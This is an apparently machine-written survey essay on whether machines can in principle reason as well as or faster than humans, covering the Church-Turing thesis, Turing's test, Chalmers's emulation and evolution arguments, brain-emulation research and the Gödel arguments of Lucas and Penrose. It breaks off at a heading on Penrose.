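# Whether machines can in principle reason as well as humans or faster, and what that would be worth

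## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that do the things people do by thinking, such as proving theorems, diagnosing illnesses, drafting contracts and planning journeys. Mathematicians, philosophers and engineers have argued since at least the 1940s about how far the attempt can go. Part of the argument is about whether anything in logic, physics or the theory of learning stops a machine from reasoning as well as a person, or faster. Part is about what such machines would be worth economically. The rest is about danger, particularly whether the case for taking the risks seriously depends on what today's systems can do or would still hold if progress stalled now.

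### Four claims that people run together

A machine that reasons as well as people might be *possible in principle*, meaning that no law of logic, mathematics or physics rules it out, whatever the cost or the date. It might be *feasible in practice*, meaning that people could build it with methods, data, energy and money they could obtain. It might be *near*, say within a few decades, or *already here*. Each claim is stronger than the one before, so evidence against a later claim does not refute the earlier ones.

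The truth-table test from elementary logic shows how wide the gap between possible and feasible can be. It determines whether a formula is always true by checking every combination of true and false for its variables. The method cannot fail in principle, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) notes that it is unworkable by hand beyond a few variables. Each extra variable doubles the number of rows, so 300 variables need about 10^90 rows, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

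Somebody could take the same view of human-level machines. Evolution produced human intelligence by ordinary physical means, so physics allows it, but perhaps the process was so complicated or lucky that nobody will ever repeat it. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) lists this among the ways to resist his own argument that such machines will come. *What General Intelligence Requires*, by the lawyer Subhomoy Bakshi (2026), argues more narrowly that neither "scaling" (bigger models, more data, more computing power) alone nor any single advance in design can produce general intelligence, because its requirements are at separate levels and progress at one does not carry over to the next. This argument casts doubt on particular routes but doesn't prove that no route exists, and Bakshi attaches five falsifiable predictions to it.

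Chalmers, for example, accepted "feasible" but denied "near". In 2010 he wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he put the chance of it before 2100 at over one-half. The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepted "near" but denied "already here" in 2005, when he predicted human-level AI by 2030.

Keeping these claims separate matters when forecasts fail. The statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 described an "intelligence explosion" of machines designing ever better machines, expected a machine far beyond any human by 2000. He was wrong about the date. His error is evidence against the claim that such machines are near, and Chalmers thinks the field's long run of failed optimism should change people's expectations a good deal. But the error is not evidence that physics forbids such machines.

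### Computation and the Church-Turing thesis

Before electronic machines took over, "computer" was a job title for the many thousands of people in business, government and research who did calculations by rote. They followed an *effective method*, which is a finite list of exact instructions that gives the result in a finite number of steps. A person could carry out such a method with only pencil and paper, and without any insight or ingenuity. Computation in the original sense means carrying out an effective method.

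In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary device that reduces this work to its simplest parts. A *Turing machine* has a paper tape marked off in squares and a scanner that looks at one square at a time. The machine is always in one of a finite number of internal states. Its current state and the symbol under the scanner determine the next step, in which the scanner prints or erases a symbol, or the tape moves one square, and the machine enters its next state. A table of rules for these steps therefore describes the machine completely. For example, two rules are enough to add one to a number written as a row of strokes. If the scanned square contains a stroke, the machine goes to the next square on the right and stays in the same state. If the square is blank, the machine prints a stroke and stops.

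Turing also showed that a single *universal* machine can do the work of any other. If its tape contains another machine's table, the universal machine looks up each step in that table and carries it out. An ordinary computer is a universal machine with a limited amount of tape.

The *Church-Turing thesis*, which Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church reached independently, is the claim that a Turing machine can carry out every effective method. Many logicians think nobody can strictly prove it, since "effective" is an informal idea, though the philosopher Saul Kripke disagreed. But the evidence for it is strong. Church's definitions of the computable functions looked nothing like Turing's tape, yet they covered exactly the same functions. Turing also argued directly from the limits of the human clerk, who can take in only so many squares at a glance, tell apart only so many symbols,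 and be in only so many relevant states of mind. The logician Kurt Gödel thought Turing had found the right definition of a mechanical procedure, but he objected to the limit on states of mind. He wrote that the mind "is not static, but constantly developing", so its states might multiply without end.

The Church-Turing thesis does not imply that a computer can do whatever a mind can. The philosopher Jack Copeland calls this mistaken inference the Church-Turing fallacy, and even specialists make it. The blog post *Did I Commit the Church-Turing Fallacy?* is by a philosopher who found the inference in his own entry on AI in a 2006 encyclopedia, where he had written that if Turing's thesis is correct, computers "can reproduce mental processes". The thesis is about work that needs no insight, while the dispute over machines is largely about insight. Applying the thesis to that dispute requires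 a further premise about what brains are. The physicist David Deutsch supplied a candidate, now called the *physical Church-Turing principle*, on which a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system. This is a claim about physics, and it is much stronger than anything Turing or Church needed in 1936.

### Turing's test of performance

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) replaces the question "Can machines think?" with a game. Turing argued that if "machine" and "think" were defined by common usage, the answer would come from something like an opinion poll, which he dismissed as absurd. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. A machine then takes the man's place, and the new question is whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before.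 Later in the paper, the machine plays against a man, which is closer to the version most people know. Typed messages hide looks and voice, so that only intellectual ability counts, and the questions can cover nearly any subject.

Turing saw that the game is unfair to machines. A man pretending to be a computer would fail at once because his arithmetic is slow and inaccurate, and a machine might likewise do something that deserves to be called thinking and still be nothing like a person. Turing called this objection very strong, but he answered that it need not trouble anybody if some machine does play well. Passing the test is therefore informative, but a machine may fail just because it is different from a person.

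The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson insisted in 1949 that a machine would have to write its sonnet out of "thoughts and emotions felt". Turing replied that, taken to its limit, this standard would leave each of us unable to credit anyone else with thought, and that in ordinary life people rely on "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He accepted that consciousness is mysterious but denied that anyone has to solve the mystery before asking what machines can do. Sixty years later, Chalmers also sets consciousness aside and measures intelligence wholly by behavior because, he argues, systems with apparently superintelligent output would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

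The paper also separates possibility from prediction. Turing asked whether "there are imaginable computers which would do well", and said he was not asking about the computers then available. He predicted that in about fifty years, machines with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits (the Manchester computer of his day had about 165,000) would leave an average interrogator with no more than a 70 percent chance of a correct identification after five minutes. That is a fairly low bar, because five minutes of conversation with a non-expert tests very little of what people do by thinking.

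### Human-level, faster and better

*Human-level reasoning* here means performing at least as well as a competent person across the tasks people do by thinking, judged by results and not by inner experience. A machine that met this standard on every task would be competent in more fields than any single human, since a competent translator is seldom also a competent tax lawyer and a competent chemist.

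Chalmers uses three grades. *AI*, in his sense, is at least as intelligent as an average human. *AI+* is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. *AI++*, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The grades come apart in argument, because someone can accept AI and doubt that it leads to AI+, for instance by holding that humans already sit near a ceiling. (Chalmers finds this implausible, but he registers it.)

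None of the three grades is about speed. Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as independent, so a machine that only runs faster has not become more intelligent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) gives the example of a supercomputer that finishes in minutes a job that would take a laptop decades, and a pocket calculator that cannot do some of the laptop's work even in principle. Turing's universality result also holds regardless of speed. Charles Babbage's nineteenth-century Analytical Engine, which he never finished, would have run about 100 times slower than the Manchester machine, but with enough storage and time it could have done the same computations.

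In practice, the distinction between reasoning faster and reasoning better blurs, because most thinking has a deadline. A simulated person running a thousand times faster than the original would do a year's thinking in under nine hours, and someone with a year to spend on a problem will usually beat an equally clever rival who has a day. But speed can't produce an idea that the thinker would never have had, however long they thought.

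### Whether "human-level" means anything

Some critics reject the question itself. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI, the usual name for a machine as broadly capable as a person) is undefined until somebody specifies a set of tasks, a weight for each task, a measure of performance, and a budget of time, computing power and other resources. The term "human-level" does not specify them, because humans differ enormously from one another and there is no agreed way to add up their abilities. Majumdar adds that humans themselves are not general, since they fail at large-scale arithmetic, which is trivial for machines.

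The central proof takes any system that does well on one task and badly on another. The system passes if all the weight is on the first task and fails if it is all on the second. A machine that handles 90 tasks out of 100 can therefore be rated excellent or useless, depending on the weights. Majumdar also claims that *arbitrarily small* changes in the weights can cost a system its general status. This overstates the theorem, because the proof needs a shift larger than the failure rate the standard tolerates. If the standard allows failure on 5 percent of the work, a system with no failures under the original weights keeps its general status after any shift of up to 5 percent.

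The basic point stands, and anyone who announces or predicts "AGI" without naming tasks and a standard has said very little. But it weakens some of the four claims more than others. The weights matter only when a machine is better than people at some tasks and worse at others. If it did at least as well as a competent person on every task in the set, its average would be at least as high under every choice of weights. So the claim that such a machine is possible in principle needs a set of tasks, a measure and a budget, but no weights. The "already here" claim is weakened much more, because existing machines are better than people at some tasks and worse at others, so two people who weight the same results differently can reach opposite verdicts.

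Chalmers answers a related worry, that there may be no single thing called intelligence, by restating his argument in terms of specific abilities. One ability, such as programming, has to help in making machines with more of it. Another, such as a particular kind of reasoning, has to matter to people and increase along with the first. He grants that abilities that go together in humans may not go together in machines, so his argument needs an extra empirical premise. Majumdar does not dispute that machines are improving, and he accepts claims about their competence at stated tasks.

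The economic question depends on how well machines do the tasks people pay for, while the question about danger depends on a different set, which would include designing weapons and getting around human control. A machine could be at human level on one set and well short of it on the other.

### The main positions

One camp holds that the brain is a physical mechanism and that nothing known in logic or physics prevents a machine from matching or outpacing it. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argue from Gödel's theorem that human mathematical insight goes beyond anything an algorithm can do. Other skeptics hold that human ability is too complex to model, or that learning it from data is *intractable*, meaning solvable in theory but requiring an amount of computation that grows too fast for anyone to supply. John Searle and Ned Block would accept that a machine might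 behave exactly like a person but deny that it would therefore understand anything, which is no objection to human-level reasoning as defined here.

Optimists expect human-level machines to be worth many times as much as today's economy, because people could copy them at will and use them for nearly any work. Others reply that output depends on its *bottlenecks*, the necessary tasks that do not improve as the rest do, and that these would make the gains smaller or slower. Still others argue that no estimate of the gains means much until it is weighed against the chance of a catastrophe.

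Some people who are concerned about such machines argue only from possibility and incentive. They argue that if the machines can exist and many parties have reason to build them, the danger is worth preparing for regardless of what current products do. A warning Turing gave in 1951 is a precedent for this argument. Others argue from the observed behavior of present systems, which gives them better evidence but also makes their case depend on how those systems turn out.

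## The case that nothing in physics or logic rules it out

The best reason to think a machine could reason as well as a person is that the human brain, which is ordinary matter, already does. In 2010 Chalmers based two arguments on this, one about copying the brain and one about how evolution produced it. He set out both as numbered premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. Both conclude that human-level AI will exist "before long", by which he means within centuries. This is a stronger claim than that such AI is possible in principle, so an objection can weaken his conclusion without counting against the possibility.

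### The emulation argument

The argument about copying runs as follows:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If people emulate it, there will be AI.

The emulation argument concludes that there will be AI before long unless something prevents it. A *machine* here is any complex system of parts that interact according to laws, which includes hearts and kidneys as well as engines. To *emulate* the brain is to simulate its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce roughly how it behaves. An emulation would have to behave as a particular person might, but it would not have to predict what that person will actually say on a given day.

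On his blog, Rationally Speaking, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci criticized the phrase "absent defeaters" in a 2009 post about a talk Chalmers had given. He complained that if a defeater is any human or natural obstacle to the project, the argument claims only that something is true unless it turns out to be false. In the published version, Chalmers limits defeaters to things that keep people from using a capacity they have, such as a nuclear war, a loss of interest or a ban. A discovery that nobody can emulate a brain would not be a defeater, because it would make the premise about capacity false.

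The premise that an emulation would be AI is the hardest to deny. If the original brain could prove a theorem or fill in a tax return, a copy with the same patterns of behavior could too. Searle's and Block's doubts about understanding do not affect this premise, because it requires only that the emulation perform as well as the brain did.

Anyone who denies that the brain is a machine has to hold that something nonphysical changes what neurons do. Dualism, the view that the mind is something more than matter, does not imply this on its own, and Chalmers himself is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness. A dualist who thinks that consciousness accompanies brain activity without altering it has to agree that the same activity would produce the same behavior. The objection depends on a stronger view, which goes back to Descartes, that nonphysical processes steer the brain.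 It also depends on the separate claim that those processes can be neither simulated nor created artificially. If they followed regular laws, a program might be able to model them. And since an ordinary pregnancy somehow brings them about in a new brain, the dualist has to explain why no other arrangement of matter could.

If this view is right, some neurons fire, or fail to fire, in ways that their chemistry and physical inputs don't explain. Chalmers sees little evidence for that, but he doesn't consider the question entirely settled while people know so little about the brain and consciousness. A complete enough record of a living brain could settle it, but nobody has one.

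Most of the argument is over the premise that people will be able to emulate the brain. Chalmers derives it from the claims that a computer can simulate microphysical processes as closely as anyone likes, and that simulating any machine's microphysics is a way to emulate the machine. The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* invited commentaries on his paper, and Awret (2012), in *Introduction*, sorted them by the premises they attack. The cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky denies that anyone can simulate microphysics arbitrarily closely. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield holds that the brain is non-computational, and the cybernetics researcher Francis Heylighen argues that it is inseparable from its surroundings.

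Chalmers answered that if intelligence requires a body and a culture, builders can supply them, either by putting the machine in a robot among other thinkers or by simulating the surroundings as well. This takes more resources but doesn't change the logic of the argument. He answered the worry that the brain is too complex by estimating how long it would take to simulate. He thought it more than likely that by 2100 people would simulate individual cells, their connections and their plasticity (the way connections change with experience) very well. He allowed another century for any remaining structure and one more for bodies and environments. He admitted that these "seat-of-the-pants estimates are not science".

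Someone who thinks three centuries is too short is disputing whether machines that reason as well as humans are feasible, and can still accept that they are possible in principle. To deny that, they would have to agree with Plotnitsky that the physics of the brain includes something no computation can simulate.

### Deutsch's principle

*Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (Deutsch, 1985) addresses whether physics includes anything of that kind. Deutsch started from the premise that physical objects do all computing, so what a device can compute depends on the laws of physics. In an example from Quanta Magazine's *Quantized Columns* (2015), a person multiplying on an abacus looks nothing like a silicon chip running a flight simulator, but both obey the same laws. According to Deutsch's principle, a universal computer working by "finite means" can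 perfectly simulate any finite physical system. A computer works by finite means if, at each step, only a finite part of it is in motion, the motion depends only on the state of a finite part, and a finite rule specifies the motion.

*Perfect simulation* also has an exact meaning. If someone prepares the system and the computer in matching ways and runs the same experiment on both, every possible result has the same probability in each. Because only the probabilities have to match, a simulated brain need not do what the original does on a given occasion. This partly answers the worry that brains are chaotic, with tiny differences growing until two nearly identical brains act differently.

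The principle fails in Newtonian physics. The possible states of a classical system form a continuum, but a Turing machine has only countably many possible finite inputs, so it can approximate the system ever more closely but can't match it perfectly. Deutsch described a universal *quantum* computer and proved that it can perfectly simulate any real physical system with a finite-dimensional state space, which roughly means a limited number of distinguishable states. His computer can compute exactly the same functions of whole numbers as a Turing machine, though it can do some other tasks faster.

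The conjecture is that every finite system in nature is of this kind. Deutsch wrote that the question "must remain open" until physicists better understand the state space and dynamics of the universe, but he thought the little they knew favored the principle. His evidence came from the thermodynamics of black holes, which implies that a system inside a surface of area *A* has at most

*N* = exp(*Ac*³/4*ħG*)

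distinguishable states, where *c* is the speed of light, *ħ* the reduced Planck constant and *G* the gravitational constant. For a sphere 20 centimeters across, big enough to hold a brain, the exponent is about 10^68. Nobody would ever simulate a brain by tracking that many states. But the number is finite, so if the bound and quantum theory are both right, Deutsch's proof already covers the brain.

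Deutsch considered the principle an empirical claim, like the third law of thermodynamics, under which no finite process can cool anything to absolute zero. No single experiment could refute either, but a well-tested theory could, for instance by implying that some device computes what no Turing machine can. Deutsch saw nothing paradoxical in such a theory. So anyone who denies the principle is relying on physics that nobody has yet confirmed, unless, like Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, they object that systems as complex as the brain can't be modeled mathematically in the way a simulation would need.

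### Why the brain need not be a digital computer

Suppose the brain does use processes that no computer can reproduce. Penrose believes this because of Gödel's theorem, but he still thinks the brain is a mechanical system, one that relies on nonalgorithmic quantum processes. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus denied that the brain follows symbolic rules, but his view also allows it to be some other kind of mechanism. Chalmers replies to both that an AI does not have to be a classical computer, or a computer at all. If brain tissue can use these processes, an artificial device could in principle use them too.

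The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord objected that humans exceed the computational limits of Turing machines and AI cannot. Chalmers answered that if humans are natural systems that exceed those limits, then nature contains processes that do so, and he could see no obvious reason why builders couldn't use them. Even an ordinary computer, if it could observe and manipulate the physical world, might issue computable instructions that led to the assembly of a machine that exceeds those limits.

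Anyone who claims that machines could never reason as well as humans therefore has to show both that the brain does something no computer can simulate and that nothing people make could ever do it by the same physical means. Gödel's theorem has no bearing on the second point.

### What neural networks can represent

In 1989 George Cybenko proved a narrower result about neural networks, the layered systems of simple units behind most current AI. He showed that a network with one layer of units between input and output can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as anyone likes, if the layer has enough units. Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White published a similar proof the same year. Mathematicians call these results *universal approximation theorems*.

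This is easy to see with a single input. Each unit's output rises from 0 to 1 as the input passes a threshold, and a large enough weight makes the rise an almost vertical step. Subtracting a step from another that starts slightly earlier leaves a block that is 1 between the two thresholds and 0 elsewhere. Scaling each block to the height of the target curve at that point and adding the blocks together gives a bar chart that follows the curve. If the slope of the curve never exceeds *L*, then *n* equal bars on the interval from 0 to 1 keep the error to about *L*/(2*n*), so doubling the number of bars halves the error.

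So if some continuous function describes how a person's responses depend on what they have seen and heard, some network approximates it. But that network may need far too many units. Dividing each of 100 inputs into ten bars, for example, makes a grid of 10^100 cells, which nobody could ever build. Better-designed networks need many fewer units when a function has helpful structure, but the theorems do not guarantee that human reasoning has any. They also do not provide a way to find the right weights. Training fits the weights to a finite set of examples, and the resulting network can handle those examples but fail on everything else.

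The mathematical existence of such a network is also weak evidence that anyone can build it. A table listing a good reply to every possible message of up to a million characters exists mathematically too, and nobody takes that as a reason to expect AI. The theorems rebut the claim that such networks cannot represent what people do, but they don't show that affordable training will find a network that does.

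### How far brain emulation has got

Neuroscientists have begun trying to emulate brains, as Chalmers says people will be able to do. The fullest survey, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), counts a model as an emulation only if it matches a brain's outputs through the same internal causes. A language model trained on someone's diary does not meet this standard. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it would most likely invent one, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

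The usual first step is a *connectome*, a map of every neuron and its connections. Researchers preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometers thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes.

The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons. John White and colleagues published its wiring in 1986, after 15 years of work, by combining slices from five animals. Nearly four decades later, the models built on it still did fairly little. OpenWorm, a community project begun in 2011, produces basic crawling, but its neurons drive the body without receiving sensory feedback. BAAIWorm, from 2024, adds simple sensing and a realistic zigzag crawl. In 2011 the researcher David Dalrymple wrote that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if simulating the worm was still an open problem in 2020. According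 to Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* (2025), the problem was still open when that article was published.

One reason is that the wiring leaves a lot out. In a 2023 experiment described by Zanichelli and colleagues, Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often differed from what the wiring predicted because some travel outside the synapses (the junctions between neurons).

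Work on the fruit fly is more encouraging. A consortium published the connectome of an adult female's brain, with 139,255 neurons, in 2024, and a complete map of a male's central nervous system followed in September 2026, according to the Chinese news report *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026). Philip Shiu and colleagues used the female map to model the whole brain, with over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Each model neuron adds up the signals it receives and fires when the total crosses a threshold. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* quotes their main finding, that switching on the model's sugar- or water-sensing neurons correctly predicted which other neurons respond to tastes and are needed for the fly to start feeding.

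In 2024, another group modeled the fly's visual system from its wiring and a guess about what the circuit is for. They trained the model to detect moving objects in video, and the activity it predicted for each neuron reportedly agreed with recordings from real flies. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* describes a long dispute over whether a wiring diagram can reveal how a brain works at all, and these results show that it reveals a fair amount in the fly.

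Shiu's model had no body. In March 2026 Eon Systems, the startup where he now works, announced that it had added one, and showed a virtual fly walking, grooming and feeding. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body* pointed out that the company had released the old brain model but not the new connection to the body. *La mosca virtual con cerebro real* (2026), from the Spanish tech blog Digitaltoo, explains that a few selected neurons send commands to turn, speed up or extend the mouthparts, and the body model converts these into movement. By this account, the simulated brain steers the fly but doesn't control its individual leg muscles. That is more modest than the article's claim that the result is a biological brain running in silicon.

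A team including Mason McGill of the Janelia Research Campus presented a digital fly with a more detailed link between its nervous system and body at a neuroscience conference in Washington in November 2026. They connected each of 96 leg muscles to the motor neurons that contract it, and did the same for thousands of bristles and other sensors. Xu reports that when the team prompted the digital fly to walk left or right, the neurons carrying signals down from its brain showed activity patterns similar to those in living flies. Activating those neurons while it walked forward made it turn.

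Lifelike movement is weak evidence by itself, though. In *The digital sphinx* (2026), Tuthill and three colleagues connected a worm's connectome to a fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The hybrid walked very realistically, but a worm has no legs, so the trained network must have supplied the walking. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault found a similar weakness in the fly-brain demonstrations that spread online after the release of the male map. He reports that the fly in the video-game demonstration had overlearned a single track and made little use of what it saw. The models that predicted the activity of particular neurons provide stronger evidence.

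Much of the data a brain emulation would need is still unmeasured. Zanichelli and colleagues found that nobody has recorded more than 90 percent of an animal's neurons at once, cell by cell. The closest attempts cover about 80 percent of the brain in larval zebrafish and half the neurons in the worm, for minutes or hours at a time, and usually too slowly to detect individual firings. Electron microscopes reveal little about the receptors and ion channels that determine how a neuron responds. Most models also omit neuromodulators, the chemicals that change how whole circuits behave. Nobody knows which of these details an emulation could do without.

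Mapping a human brain is far harder than mapping a fly's. The largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimeter with about 120,000 neurons, out of about 70 million in the whole brain. A human sample of the same size contains about 16,000 identified cells, and researchers have fully checked 104 of them. The cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the worm to about $100 in recent zebrafish work. At $100 per neuron, a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain, with roughly 86 billion neurons, would cost $8.6 trillion. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate of $7 billion to $21 billion for a mouse brain, which covers only proofreading by people. The $7 billion figure is at the low end of that range.

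The difficulty of recording living neurons may be a bigger obstacle to emulating a human brain than money. Researchers can study dead tissue for as long as they need, but physical constraints severely limit how many neurons they can record in a living mammal. They would therefore have to infer how each neuron behaves from its structure and chemistry, which nobody can yet do reliably even for a worm. Zanichelli and colleagues consider the recording limit a more basic problem than hardware, although estimates of the brain's computing power vary widely.

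These limits are on measuring living brains, not on simulating them, so they don't suggest that any law of physics rules out emulation. They are a reason to doubt confident dates, such as Eon's plan to emulate a mouse brain within two years. The natural milestone is a worm emulation that correctly predicts how a real worm responds to interventions its builders had never seen.

### The argument from evolution

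Chalmers's other argument is based on evolution. Its premises are that evolution produced human-level intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously", and that if evolution could do this, people can produce AI before long. Natural selection produced intelligence without foresight. People can plan ahead, so they ought to be able to do it much faster, and they can take a completely different route.

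A critic could reject the argument by saying that evolution had supernatural help, but that means giving up the ordinary biological account of human origins. They could also say that evolution's history was too long and complicated for people to match. Chalmers concedes that hundreds of millions of years of evolution involve far more complexity than a brain does, but he would be surprised if people had to match that complexity to produce intelligence. Finally, a critic could say that evolution was extraordinarily lucky.

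Luck is the most interesting of these because it can't be dismissed as too improbable. Suppose intelligence evolves on only one suitable planet in a trillion. In a big enough universe it still evolves somewhere, and everyone who wonders how hard it was lives on one of the lucky planets. They would find that intelligence had evolved on their planet whether it was easy to evolve or nearly impossible, so its evolution there is little evidence of how hard it was. This is called an *observer-selection effect*.

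Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom tried to rescue the argument in their 2012 commentary. They relied partly on the *self-indication assumption*, a rule that gives more weight to theories on which more observers exist. If intelligence evolves on one suitable planet in a thousand, we should expect a billion times as many intelligent species as if it evolves on one in a trillion. If those species have similar populations, the rule implies that someone who started out undecided between the two rates should favor the higher one by a billion to one. Chalmers is fairly sympathetic to the rule, but it is notorious for favoring any theory on which there are more observers, however weak the other evidence for that theory.

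Shulman and Bostrom also cite octopuses, which evolved considerable intelligence separately from humans. Observer selection guarantees only that people will find intelligence in their own ancestry, so finding it in octopuses is evidence that it is not so hard to evolve. This evidence is limited because octopuses fall well short of human reasoning, and the lucky step toward that level may have come after octopus-level intelligence or before the two lineages split. Awret reports that Shulman and Bostrom concluded that human-level intelligence on an Earth-like planet is not exceedingly improbable.

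Chalmers thought the doubts about complexity and observers were serious enough to rank the evolutionary argument behind emulation. But even if intelligence evolved through extreme luck, that would threaten only the prospect of finding it by search. Emulation would copy a brain that already exists, so it doesn't depend on how likely that brain was to evolve.

### Whether "emulating human ability" is well defined

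Philosophers can also object that the conclusion has no clear meaning. Maguire, Moser and Maguire (2020) argue in *Are people smarter than machines?* that nobody can formally state what it would mean for a machine to "emulate" human ability, which they define as matching or exceeding it, not copying a brain. They argue this because the Church-Turing thesis is itself informal, and people may have intuitive abilities that nobody knows how to describe.

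They add a short proof that even if someone could state the question, nobody could answer it by testing. An examiner questions a sealed box to find out whether it computes some function correctly, and approves it after finitely many questions. A second box could give the same answers to those questions but a wrong answer to one the examiner never asked. The examiner must then wrongly approve the second box too. So no finite examination can establish that a machine will always get things right.

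The proof is sound, but it applies equally to people. No finite exam establishes that a student can add, yet nobody concludes that "able to add" is undefined. The proof depends on there being a fact about whether the box computes the function, and shows only that the box's answers so far cannot guarantee that it does.

Maguire and colleagues also deny that machines surpass humanity at Go. AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players, but its developers then built AlphaGo Zero, which beat AlphaGo 100 games to 0. Maguire and colleagues say that humanity must therefore have known something about the game that AlphaGo did not. They credit people with whatever their machines achieve, and by this standard no machine could ever surpass humanity. Human-level reasoning is a lower standard, since a machine only has to match a competent person. Maguire and colleagues accept questions close to this one,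 such as how hard it is to simulate human translation to a given level of accuracy.

A brain emulation would also offer evidence that testing cannot. Deutsch observed that people trust calculators because they believe the physical theory behind the design, not because they have checked the answers, since checking only compares one machine with another. If researchers had good evidence that every part of an emulated brain worked like its original, they would have the same kind of reason to expect sensible answers to new questions.

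## The argument from Gödel's theorem

The best-known argument that logic itself limits machines starts from a theorem Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Lucas and Penrose both concluded from it that no computer can match human mathematical understanding. If they are right, a computer cannot simulate whatever mathematicians' brains do, and the emulation argument fails for computers.

### What Gödel proved

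A *formal system* consists of axioms and exact rules for deriving further statements from them. Peano arithmetic, for example, has axioms about zero, addition, multiplication and counting up by one, along with mathematical induction. A system is *consistent* if its rules never lead to both a statement and its negation. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem is that every consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic is incomplete, meaning it can neither prove nor disprove some statement of arithmetic.

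Gödel gave every formula and every proof a number, so that claims about what the system can prove became claims about whole numbers. He then constructed a statement, *G*, that is true exactly when the system cannot prove *G*. If the system did prove *G*, then *G* would be false, and the system could confirm that the proof exists and so prove the negation of *G* as well. A consistent system therefore cannot prove *G*, and that is all it takes for *G* to be true. (Gödel needed slightly more than consistency to show that the system cannot disprove *G* either. J. Barkley Rosser later removed the extra assumption by using a different statement.)

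*G* is equivalent to the claim that a computation searching through all possible proofs for a proof of *G* never halts. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from the first. The system can prove "if this system is consistent, then *G*", so if it could also prove its own consistency, it could prove *G*. A consistent system of this kind therefore cannot prove its own consistency.

### Lucas's argument

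Lucas (1961) argued in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* that any machine has only a finite number of kinds of operation and built-in assumptions. Someone could in principle write these down as the rules and axioms of a formal system, and everything the machine produces as true would be a theorem of that system. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, there is a Gödel sentence that it can't produce as true, but a person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true. Lucas concluded that the machine is not a complete model of the person's mind. He argued that adding randomness doesn't help, because a machine that chooses at random among permitted steps still takes only permitted steps.

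The argument is powerful because it applies to any machine anyone proposes. An engineer could add the missing sentence as a new axiom, but the improved machine would have a Gödel sentence of its own. Even a machine that kept adding Gödel sentences forever would follow some finite rule, and the machine, including that rule, would have a Gödel sentence too. Lucas compared the dispute to a game in which his opponent has to name a definite machine and Lucas then finds something it can't do.

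His conclusion is narrower than it sounds. Lucas admitted that the question the machine cannot answer is a niggling, even trivial one, and he thought machines might outperform people in nearly every other respect. Competent people almost never have to judge the Gödel sentence of a complicated program. So a machine could reach human-level reasoning, as defined here, even if Lucas were right, and machine results in research mathematics do not refute his argument.

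### Turing's and Putnam's replies

Turing had already answered an argument of this kind in 1950. He pointed out that people often give wrong answers too, and that a question that stumps one machine might not stump another. Lucas replied that he was not asking whether minds are superior, only whether any single machine is equivalent to a mind. This deals with the point about other machines, but people's mistakes are a bigger problem for him, because Gödel's theorem covers only consistent systems and people contradict themselves.

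The philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines. In standard logic, everything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent machine could prove anything, including its own Gödel sentence. Lucas answered that people are not willing to assert just anything. They treat contradictions as mistakes and withdraw them, which makes them fallible but not fundamentally inconsistent. He added that a fallible machine that corrected itself would still be subject to Gödel's theorem.

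This last claim is hasty. Gödel's theorem applies only to sets of statements that a mechanical procedure can list. If a machine can withdraw its assertions, there may be no such procedure for listing the ones it will never withdraw, and then the theorem doesn't apply directly to them. By Lucas's own account, people correct themselves in much the same way.

Putnam's better-known objection, published in 1960 against a similar argument by Ernest Nagel and James Newman, is that Gödel's reasoning lets a person prove only that *if* the system is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true. The system can prove that too. To assert the sentence outright, the person has to know that the system is consistent, and nobody has a general method to check this for a system as complicated as a brain.

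Lucas conceded that there is no absolute proof of a machine's consistency and that the most anyone can say is that the machine is consistent if we are. He still thought people could reasonably assert their own consistency, partly because thought would be impossible without assuming it and partly because they are determined to remove any contradiction they find. But people can be determined to remove contradictions without knowing whether any remain. Lucas himself mentioned naive set theory, which had seemed like common sense until it turned out to be inconsistent.

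Even if people knew that they were consistent, they could conclude that a machine was consistent only if they knew that its reasoning matched their own. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, noted that nobody could learn this by introspection. Scientists might learn it by studying brains, but they would be using information from outside the formal system. A machine with the same information could also conclude that it was consistent, without contradiction.

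### Penrose and the unknowable algorithm

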